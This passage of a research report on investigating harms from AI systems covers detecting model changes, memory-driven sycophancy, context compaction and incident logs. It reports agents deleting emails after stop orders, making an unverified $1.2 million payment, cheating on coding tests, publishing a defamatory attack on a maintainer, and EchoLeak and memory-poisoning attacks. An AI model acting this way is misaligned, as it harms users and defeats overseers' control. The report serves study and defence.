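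The best-known comparison of this kind shows how a fixed test set can mislead. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on several tasks, one of which was to decide, thinking step by step, whether a number was prime. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 did far worse on this task in June than in March. News reports then announced that ChatGPT was getting stupider, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* recounts.

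The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks even if it couldn't tell primes from other numbers. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, the model's behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt) had changed, but its capability (what it is able to do) had been poor all along.

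Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, which seems to contradict the objection. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and more than half of the composites in that range are even. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. The March version could therefore have identified the easy composites in the revised test and answered "prime" by default for the rest.

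The revised paper also has evidence that the model responded differently to an instruction. GPT-4's replies shrank from an average of 638 characters in March to 4 in June, because the June version did not follow the request to think step by step and gave only an answer. When Chen and colleagues left that request out, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so the gap fell from 33 percentage points to 9.

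A change in behaviour is enough for deciding whether an update caused a harm, because a dangerous dose harms the customer even if the model could have worked out a safe one. But the repair depends on what changed, since a lost capability may require another model, while a changed response to an instruction may only require a new prompt. The pharmacy should also avoid the flaw in the original test. If its test set contains only questions that the assistant ought to refuse, a version that refuses everything will get full marks.

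### How many runs a comparison needs

Harmful replies are usually much rarer than wrong answers about prime numbers, so testers must run each version many times to detect a change in their rate. In the invented pharmacy figures, for example, the new model raised the rate of harmful replies from 1% to 3% with memory off.

They first have to choose how often they are willing to be wrong. A common choice is 5% significance and 80% power. With these settings, the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and it detects a real change of the chosen size 80% of the time. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the standard rule that the smallest change detectable at these settings is 2.8 standard errors. The standard error measures how much the difference between two measured rates varies by chance. With n runs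 of each version, it is

√[(0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) / n] = √(0.039 / n)

The difference to be detected is 0.02. Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to 0.02 and solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × 0.039 / 0.02² ≈ 765

So the testers need about 770 runs per version, or 1,540 altogether. They should expect about 8 harmful replies from the old version and 23 from the new one.

Smaller tests are easy to misread. If the true rate rose from 1% to 3% and each version were run only 100 times, the new version would look no worse than the old one more than a fifth of the time. Smaller changes also take far more runs to detect, about 2,300 per version to tell 1% from 2%.

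The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Runs on six rewordings of one question are not, because a model that gets one wrong will often get the others wrong too. Kaplan therefore counts the question and its rewordings as one unit when estimating the error.

If the rate did rise from 1% to 3%, the old version would have replied harmlessly in at least two-thirds of the cases where the new version gave a harmful reply, though the test can't show which cases.

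### Different answers from the same weights

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same request, partly because the software normally samples each token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so identical requests should get identical answers.

An unchanged model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even when it is set to always pick the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces this mainly to how busy the server is. Servers process several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round off as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely,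 the rounding can decide which one the model picks. Each later token depends on the text before it, so the rest of the output can then differ too.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times to an open-weight Qwen model at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, which all began with the same 102 tokens. After that, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a separate speed test, such software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

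*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of variation hardly affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but substantially affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. Borderline decisions, such as whether to refuse a doubtful request, may therefore be among the least stable. This variation occurs when servers are working correctly, unlike the errors caused by the serving faults that affected Claude in 2025.

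If an investigator repeats a customer's question and gets a different answer, that does not show that the model changed. The investigator also needs to know how much an unchanged model's answers vary between runs. Kaplan measured this by having each of 40 model configurations answer every question twice. On one set of questions, the results of the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. One unmodified model's results also varied by up to about 3 points across different servers. Testing the old and new versions side by side is therefore safer than comparing today's run with a score from months ago.

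### Comparing outputs with a reference copy

A fixed test set shows only whether the scores on its questions changed. A two-sample test is broader, because it compares all the text from two sources and estimates whether both could be the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one for customers who rent an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and want to know whether the hosting company has altered it.

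1. The tester picks a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia text and asked for a continuation of up to 50 tokens.
2. The tester collects about 10 continuations of each prompt from the published weights and another 10 from the hosted service.
3. For each pair of continuations of the same prompt, a program counts the positions where the two have the same token.
4. The program averages these counts for pairs within the reference set, pairs within the hosted set, and mixed pairs with one continuation from each. The test statistic is the reference average plus the hosted average, minus twice the mixed average.
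5. The program shuffles all the continuations into two random groups and recalculates the statistic, many times over. If the real value is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the two sources probably differ.

Suppose pairs from the reference match in 20 positions on average, pairs from the hosted service in 22, and mixed pairs in 17. The statistic is 20 + 22 − 2 × 17 = 8. If the two sources were the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to 0.

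In trials with known alterations, such as watermarking and quantization (storing the weights as less precise numbers to save money), the test had a median power of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company serves a model) for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. One of the largest differences was in Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B, which was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

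Text can differ without a difference in quality or safety. On a programming task, the size of the statistic was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that identical models could look different when run on different serving software, so some of the 11 endpoints may have been using Meta's weights. It also found that the test had less than 20% power to detect quantized versions of smaller models, so passing is weak evidence that a small model is unaltered.

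A dishonest supplier might also swap the model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test designed to be harder to evade in this way. According to *DiFR* (2025), the tester gets one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then finds where the service's answer ranks among them. If the service runs the same model, the ranks spread evenly from low to high.

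Substitution is most likely when a company buys access through an unofficial reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three such services, which claim to sell access to models like GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 to people who can't easily buy it directly. At some endpoints, the evidence was consistent with the service misstating which model was answering. If the pharmacy's supplier was such a reseller, an investigator would have to establish which model had answered the customer before blaming the developer for changing it.

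For closed models such as GPT or Claude, outsiders have no reference copy. They can use the service's earlier outputs instead, but only if somebody saved enough of them before the incident. Contracts can also hinder testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that prohibit or might discourage benchmarking.

### Watching token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. Small changes show up in these probabilities much sooner than in the text, because a probability can move from 60% to 58% without changing any words. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a service the letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the probabilities. They repeat this and compare the averages from two periods, using the same kind of shuffling as Gao and colleagues.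 In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of additional training. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked some of the companies what had happened, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

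Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method that needs only text, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned probabilities. The method uses the near-ties that cause trouble at temperature 0. It looks for prompts where two tokens are so close in probability that the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and the service then returns the same token every time. Over 23 days the method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters.

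Frequent checks raise false alarms even if nothing ever changes, about one every 20 days for a daily test at 5% significance. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) deals with this by adding up evidence over time, using statistics designed for continuous checking. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) instead required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average.

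When investigators examine an incident, this monitoring helps mainly by showing when an endpoint changed. If the pharmacy's endpoint changed on the evening before dangerous replies began, the model-change explanation deserves a closer look. But the monitoring can't distinguish new weights from new serving software, and many of the changes it detects are probably too small to affect anyone. Finding no change counts against a model change at that endpoint, though the developer could have sent the customer's request to other servers.

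### Tests with access to the weights

A developer can examine the model directly, and so can a regulator if the developer cooperates. The natural first step is to rerun the pre-release safety evaluations on the stored version that was in service at the time of the incident. Testers should run this version and the previous one under identical conditions, without the product's system prompt, memory or tools. Any difference between the two beyond chance then comes from the weights. If the newer version's results also differ from those published at its release, either the test conditions have changed or the company released a different version from the one it evaluated.

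A bare setup isolates the model, but it also removes anything the model may have been interacting with. In the pharmacy example, a bare test would detect the 2 percentage points that the new model added on its own but miss the 16 that appeared only with memory on. An unremarkable result therefore doesn't rule out the model as a cause, so investigators still have to test both versions in the rebuilt incident.

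The amount of reasoning the model does before answering can also hide a change. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. The comparison copy received the same questions with only correct answers, so any difference came from the harmful content, not the extra training. Kaplan then asked each copy questions about whether it would seek more resources or influence than its task required. With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers was almost indistinguishable from the comparison copy. With reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often, and the share of new medical questions it answered harmfully rose from 2% to 42%.

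Kaplan trained these small models to misbehave, so the figures may not apply to a commercial update. But companies do adjust reasoning in deployed products, as Anthropic did in Claude Code in March 2026. Testers should use the reasoning setting that was active when the harm occurred, and try the others too.

Chat tests can also miss misbehavior that appears when a model works as an agent. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that had learned to cheat in coding tasks. After further safety training, the model looked well behaved in chat evaluations but still misbehaved as an agent.

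Researchers who have a model's weights can study its internal workings as well as its answers. Comparing the internal workings of two versions is called model diffing. As a model processes text, its layers pass along large sets of numbers called activations. Certain patterns in these activations, called features, correspond to topics, styles or traits. One way to compare versions is to find the direction in the activations that separates replies showing a trait, such as sycophancy, from replies that don't. Researchers then measure how far the new version's activations have moved in that direction on the same prompts.

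In 2025, OpenAI used model diffing to study models that became broadly misaligned after training on bad answers in one narrow area. It found features linked to misaligned personas, including one for a "toxic" character, that were more active after the training. When the researchers artificially strengthened or weakened these features, the bad behaviour increased or decreased, which is stronger evidence than a correlation that the features contribute to it.

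A shift in such a feature can help investigators find the training data or reward that produced it, which comparing outputs can't do. It is less helpful for explaining a single reply. In Kaplan's experiment, the internal readings, taken with reasoning off, moved steadily as the share of harmful training data rose, but the answers given with reasoning on hardly changed until that share reached 90%. A developer could therefore find a worrying change inside a model even though that change played no part in the reply a customer received. To test whether it did, investigators would have to run the model on the text it received in that conversation and check whether weakening the feature makes the harmful reply less likely.

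## Experiments on memory and personalization

If a developer compares two versions of a model without including the user's memory, the test omits everything the system had saved about the person who was harmed. That saved text can change a reply as much as new weights can. To measure its effect, researchers keep the model fixed and vary the information it receives about the user.

### How a remark gets into a later conversation

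A model's weights don't change when it talks to a customer, so the software around it has to save anything the model will need later and put that text back into the context. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into extraction, retrieval and formatting.

Suppose a customer tells the pharmacy's assistant in March that a doctor has doubled her dose for two weeks. During extraction, a language model reads the conversation and writes short notes. One might be "takes a double dose", which leaves out the two-week limit. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT may write such notes after any turn of a conversation, while Claude writes them at the end of a session.

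When the customer comes back in September, the software retrieves the notes that seem related to her new question. Pulipaka and colleagues report that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually seem to load a fixed set of notes at the start of each conversation instead of selecting them for each question. The software then formats the notes by adding a few words of explanation and places them before the question, often in the system prompt.

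Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, write the whole chain as

M = Extract(D), R = Retrieve(q, M), y = G(q, R)

An AI system with memory stores notes from past conversations and retrieves some of them when it answers a new question. If the retrieved notes change, the answer can change even though the model and the question are the same. Xiang and colleagues tested this by putting a single natural-sounding but misleading memory before factual questions, such as a user's recollection from school that the Great Wall is visible from space. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 56.1% to 40.2%.

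Agents that can edit files often write their own notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and recommends a keep-everything method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent records in its user profile that the user prefers this method. In a new session, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, and the agent tells the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving. Someone who read only the second conversation would probably blame the model for the strange advice.

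### The same model with and without a history

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 US students took their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

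Each model answered with no history, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile condensed from those conversations. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. The changes below are regression estimates, in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with memory profile | Change with full conversations |
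|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The effect depends on the model, and GPT 5.1 showed none. The figures for Llama are less certain because it produced gibberish with 38% of the students' conversations, and the researchers excluded those.

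For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it was drawn from. But only the profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may have mattered more than the facts about the student, though their design can't separate the two effects.

Bensal and colleagues did separate them. They generated conversations in which a user defends a mistaken belief, then looked at questions that a model had answered correctly with no history. They counted how often it switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions, they varied both the text the model received and the wording around it:

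| | Minimal wording | Wording that presents the text as memories |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Replacing the conversation with notes added 15 points under the minimal wording. Changing only the wording added 9 points with the full conversation and less than 4 with the notes. Extracting notes therefore did more harm here than changing the wording, but an integrator could still make the problem better or worse by changing the wording alone.

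The notes misled the models more than the conversations did because the notes left out the assistant's replies. With Mem0, a commercial memory product, the models adopted the user's view on 43.7% of moral questions when the earlier assistant had supported the user, and on 42.1% when it had disagreed. The rate fell to 6.9% only when the user had accepted the correction. An investigator who sees the assistant disagree with the user in the old conversation may rule out memory as a cause, even though the saved note contains only the user's mistake.

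These effects were large for moral questions and small for scientific and medical ones. With Mem0, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's answer on 41.2% of the moral questions, compared with 5.7% when it read the full conversation. On the science and medicine questions, no memory product raised the rate above 3.7%, possibly because the models were more confident in those answers.

*PersistBench* reports the highest failure rates of these studies. Half of the 18 models it tested gave a sycophantic reply to at least 97% of the questions. This figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a question as failed if any of three replies was sycophantic. GPT-5.2, the best of the 18, failed on 36% of the questions with one reply per question and on 59% with three.

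The controls are more useful to an investigator. On a smaller sample, Pulipaka and colleagues kept the questions but swapped in memories from other test cases. Failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%, which shows that the content of the memories, not just their presence, caused most of the failures. With no memories, five models still failed about 30% of the time on average. Some of these failures may be scoring errors, because the grading model was given the user's stored beliefs even when the tested model was not.

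### Notes that go further than the user did

Mao and colleagues tested 16 models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user stated a claim in one chat and asked related questions in a new one, so the claim could reach the second chat only through the agent's notes. Agents relied on the claim in 68.1% of follow-ups when they had saved it, compared with 35.6% when they had not.

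The agents chose what to save, so the comparison was not randomized, and some tasks may have made both saving and failing more likely. But the gap was still 28 points between runs of the same task, and 25 points between runs of the same model in the same program.

The agent program affected the failure rate about as much as the model did. GLM-5.1 failed in 69.6% of runs in Hermes-Agent and 20.7% in OpenClaw, while MiniMax-M2.7 did far worse in OpenClaw than in Hermes-Agent. Newer models were safer overall, but a saved claim still raised the latest generation's failure rate from 16.8% to 40.8%.

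A note can also do harm when the user has said nothing false. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had Claude models do small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session and gave the same model a simulated task with much more at stake. In one, the agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

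Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took the unsafe action in less than 1% of runs. With the notes, Sonnet took it in 66–81% of runs and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the type of task.

Liang and colleagues distinguish between errors in writing a note and errors in using it. For example, a user might let an agent skip confirmation only for file clean-ups. If the note reads "do not ask for confirmation", an agent that follows it exactly will skip confirmation everywhere. If the note mentions clean-ups and the agent applies it to payments anyway, the fault lies in how the model uses the note. Correcting the note would fix the first problem but might not fix the second.

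Graders rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction, but the broader notes did not consistently lead to more unsafe actions. Reading a note is therefore not enough to show whether it affects the model's actions, and an investigator has to run the model with and without it.

One kind of note can also change a model's behavior when another kind has little effect. In a coding test that the agent could pass only by cheating, notes from earlier legitimate repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but hardly affected Fable 5. But after a user had complained about feedback that missed errors, Fable 5's notes led it to report nonexistent flaws in 54% of sound arguments. Without memory, none of the models did this more than 4% of the time.

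### Drift in long conversations

The earlier part of a long conversation can affect later replies even if the system saves nothing, because it stays in the context. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tracked conversations in which a simulated user pushed models towards unsafe replies. Nearly all replies were safe at the start, but only about 45% were safe by turn 11.

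Some conversations in the experiment ran to turn 101. After 30 or 40 turns, the simulated user's messages were often harmless again, but the model's replies did not recover. Earlier messages were probably still affecting the replies, though the experiment doesn't show that accumulated text was the only cause.

Early and late turns in a conversation differ in topic as well as in how much precedes them, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of conversation length. *DelusionEval* (2026) takes messages from real conversations and varies how many of the preceding messages the model is given. It also adjusts for how often the chatbot had already shown the behaviour being measured, since a model may be continuing a pattern from its own earlier replies.

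A longer conversation can make a model more sycophantic even when the text has nothing to do with the user. Jain and colleagues gave their models unrelated conversations as long as the students' real ones, and sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the lawsuits over long chats, some changes late in a conversation may therefore have come from its length rather than from what the user said.

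### Memories that someone planted

Outsiders can also plant text in an agent's memory, for example through a document the agent reads and takes notes on. The user whose later request retrieves that text can then look like the cause of the harm, as with the AgentPoison attack.

Users can also plant memories. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes an attack in which a user tells an agent about a harmless-sounding job, hobby or project, and later makes a harmful request that fits the story. The attack succeeded 3.9% of the time without memory and about 18–25% with it. This is user manipulation spread over several sessions, and the final session may contain only a plain request.

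Honest memories can have the same effect, which complicates an investigation. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that agents with truthful, harmless memories complied with harmful requests more often than agents without memory, in most categories of harm. A remembered sentence about a user's job could have come from an honest user, a dishonest one or a web page. An investigator can't tell which from the sentence alone, and needs to know how it was written to memory.

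The same work found that Mem0 weakened safety less than two other memory systems. But Mem0 was the most sycophantic product that Bensal and colleagues tested, so a memory design can reduce one kind of harm and increase another.

### Agents that edit their own instructions

Some agents can rewrite their own standing instructions. OpenClaw keeps an agent's persona in a file, SOUL.md, which the model reads at the start of each session. The default version includes an invitation for the agent to update it. A line in that file is part of the integrator's setup if a person wrote it, and works as memory if the agent did.

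Restoring an agent's original self-description may not undo the effects of editing it. In a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, *Layered Mutability* (2026) changed an agent's self-description from careful to decisive and let the agent build up memories under the new description. After the original text was restored, the agent still replied in the decisive style because the memories remained. An investigator who reverses only the edit could therefore wrongly rule it out as the cause of the agent's behavior.

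In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, rejected the code, and an attack on him of about 1,100 words then appeared on the agent's blog. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

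Shambaugh published the persona file in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God", and its instructions included not standing down when it was right, supporting free speech, and not being an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

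The operator denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand, and said they had sent only short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech had entered the file. Some lines have spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, while others read like a model's writing. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have picked up ideas there.

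Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had written it while posing as an AI. In the first case, he thought the operator had most likely written several lines and the agent had changed or added others.

Outsiders can't settle this by analyzing the published file more closely. The operator had switched among several models from different companies, and outsiders had no activity logs beyond the agent's actions on GitHub, so they couldn't tell which model wrote the post. They also had no dated versions of the persona file. The operator and the agent each published a copy, but only after the attack, and the agent's copy lacked the last few lines.

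Someone could still run the likely models with and without the suspicious lines. If attacks were more common with the lines, that would be evidence that the lines contributed, but it would not show who wrote them or whether the operator also sent an instruction that day.

### An instruction lost from a shortened context

Many agents, including Codex, replace the earlier part of a very long session with a summary, a step called compaction. Compaction, like extraction, can leave out the condition that made a task safe.

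Also in February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The request had worked on a small test inbox. In a post quoted by Willison, Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction". The agent began deleting emails, and it kept going after she sent three messages between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. telling it to stop.

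Compaction could explain why the agent started, but not why it ignored new orders to stop. Perhaps the software did not pass those orders to the model while a series of commands was running. The setup may have contributed in another way, too. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something.

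In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test based on the incident. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b an inbox and a similar instruction, let the context reach 100,000 tokens, and compacted it. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions.

| Situation | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
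| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

The instruction survived compaction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of them (8%). In the 75 sessions where the instruction had disappeared, the agent deleted emails in 28 (37%). Repeating the instruction tests the cause better, because the summary and the inbox stayed the same. It cut the number of sessions with deletions by more than half, to 13. Something else in the summary seems to have contributed to those 13. In one session, for example, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional email.

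The 100 sessions came from 20 random starting points with five follow-up messages each, so they are not 100 independent trials. Still, the rise from 0 to 30 is large and shows that Yue's explanation is plausible, though it can't show what her agent's summary contained.

Safety instructions seem especially easy to lose this way. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction in real sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover its task by rereading its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Wang and colleagues preserved more than 90% of such instructions by extracting them separately and adding them to the summary.

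### What an investigator needs

The most important evidence is the memory as it stood when the harm occurred, including which notes the software retrieved and the wording around them. Later copies are unreliable because agents keep editing their notes. In Hermes-Agent, a background process rewrites them by default. The old text may also remain after a user tries to correct it. In one of Mao and colleagues' tests, simulated users twice asked an agent to correct or delete a saved claim, and the claim remained in its notes about three-quarters of the time.

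Liang and colleagues found that, on tasks with a single decision, notes led to 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions as transcripts of the same interactions. An investigator who ran the test with only the transcript might therefore see little harm and wrongly conclude that memory was not involved.

The investigator also needs a record of every change to the memory, with its date, its author and the material it came from. The notes often lack this information. Mao and colleagues found that agents gave the claim more authority than the user had in 38.8% of runs, and dropped its source in 25%. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related fault, in which a system merges memories and drops the limits on how far to trust them. The fault occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. Labeling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized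 actions.

An investigator who has the saved memory can repeat the harmful request many times with and without it, keeping the model and system prompt the same. Removing one note at a time can then show which note affects the response. Swapping in another user's notes, as Pulipaka and colleagues did, also helps, because removing memory entirely changes the prompt's length and format as well as its content.

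### From an average effect to one person's harm

In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, 68.1% of runs failed with a saved claim and 35.6% failed without one. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 48% of the failures with a saved claim would not have happened without it, and the rest might have happened anyway. GPT-5.2 with Mem0 gave sycophantic answers to moral questions 41.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% with no history. Under the same assumption, at least about 98% of those sycophantic answers would not have happened without the history.

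Both percentages are averages over test cases that researchers wrote or selected, so neither is the probability that memory caused a particular user's bad reply. That user may have had different notes, a different model or a different memory system. Jain and colleagues couldn't test the memory features of commercial chatbots because companies don't offer them through their APIs. For the same reason, these studies can't show whether memory made GPT-4o more sycophantic in April 2025. OpenAI said it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

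Rerunning the user's own request with the saved notes gets much closer to the actual case, but it still shows only how often a result occurs. The experiments also measure only what the model wrote or did in a simulation, so they can't show whether a person believed a reply, acted on it or would have done the same thing without it.

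## What logs and reasoning traces can show

To rerun a customer's request, an investigator needs a record of what the system read and did at the time. A saved conversation is rarely enough because it contains only part of the context the model received. Ezell and colleagues identified the records an investigator needs by starting from what can go wrong with an agent.

They sort causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. A system factor is a fixed part of the agent, such as its training data, training method, system prompt or scaffolding. A contextual factor is specific to the occasion. For example, the task may be vague, a tool may be unavailable or have more access than the job requires, or a web page may contain hidden instructions. A cognitive error is a visible mistake in what the agent did with its inputs, such as overlooking or misreading one, choosing a bad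 plan or carrying out a good plan badly. The term describes behaviour and doesn't assume that the agent has a mind like a person's.

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors. An investigator who concludes only that "the agent misunderstood the request" has not found what caused the misunderstanding.

The framework also doesn't show who should make the repair. New weights and a badly written system prompt are both system factors, although the developer controls the weights and the integrator usually controls the prompt. Stored information about a user and a manipulative message are both contextual factors.

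### The records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, system documentation and tool records. The activity log should cover every input and output of the model and the software around it, with times and version numbers. It should also include the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do. The documentation includes change logs and settings. The tool records should show what each tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart before and after the agent used it. In serious cases, investigators may also need access to the model itself.

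Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's AI assistant to reorder "my usual painkillers", and it orders 60 tablets instead of 30. An investigator who received the records one at a time might change their mind about the cause after each one.

| Record | What it contains | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The request, and a confirmation of 60 tablets | The model made a mistake |
| Full context | A saved note: "takes a double dose" | Memory caused the mistake |
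| Tool log | The search for past orders timed out | A tool failure contributed |
| Reasoning trace | "No earlier orders. Double dose, so 60." | The model thought the search had worked and found nothing |
| Change log | Two days earlier, an engineer made the scaffolding turn time-outs into empty lists | The integrator's change hid the failure from the model |

In the framework's terms, the model's misreading is a cognitive error, the time-out and the outdated note are contextual factors, and the scaffolding change is a system factor. If the pharmacy had kept only the conversation and the context, it would probably have deleted the note and left the scaffolding alone. The next customer whose search timed out could also have received a wrong order.

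Even the complete set of records doesn't show how much each factor mattered. The model might have ordered 60 tablets because of the note even if it had seen the past orders. To find out, the pharmacy would have to rerun the request with the search working, and again without the note. It can use the records to set up those tests and decide which to try first.

### Why public reports lack these records

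Public incident databases rely on news stories and voluntary submissions, which rarely include logs, so they can put different causes in the same category. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, which braked unexpectedly before one and misidentified a stop sign before the other. A database could record both as collisions with the same kind of technical cause.

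In 2025, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, through which an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The published information doesn't show whether the model misidentified those instructions as the user's or correctly identified them as outside text and followed them anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might fix the first problem but not the second. To judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate, outsiders would also need the logs, the reasoning traces and a description of the defences before and after it.

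Companies have reasons to keep such records private. Logs contain personal information and trade secrets, and a company may not know what liability it takes on by documenting a failure. Companies also delete some records and never store others. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers had agreements under which Anthropic or OpenAI normally stored nothing. If the pharmacy's customer noticed the extra tablets six weeks later, the developer might have no log to examine.

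The framework proposes including redacted logs in incident reports and keeping complete logs for investigators who request them. It also suggests keeping logs longer where mistakes could do more damage, such as when an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions.

### Finding the failed step automatically

An agent may take hundreds of steps before it fails, so researchers have tried using language models to find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called Who&When, built from 184 failed runs by teams of agents. A program reads each log and has to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step where replacing the agent's mistake with a correct action would have turned the failure into a success.

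Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their first answers. The best automated methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the step in 14.2%. On runs by a more carefully built team of agents, the best step accuracy was 8.77%.

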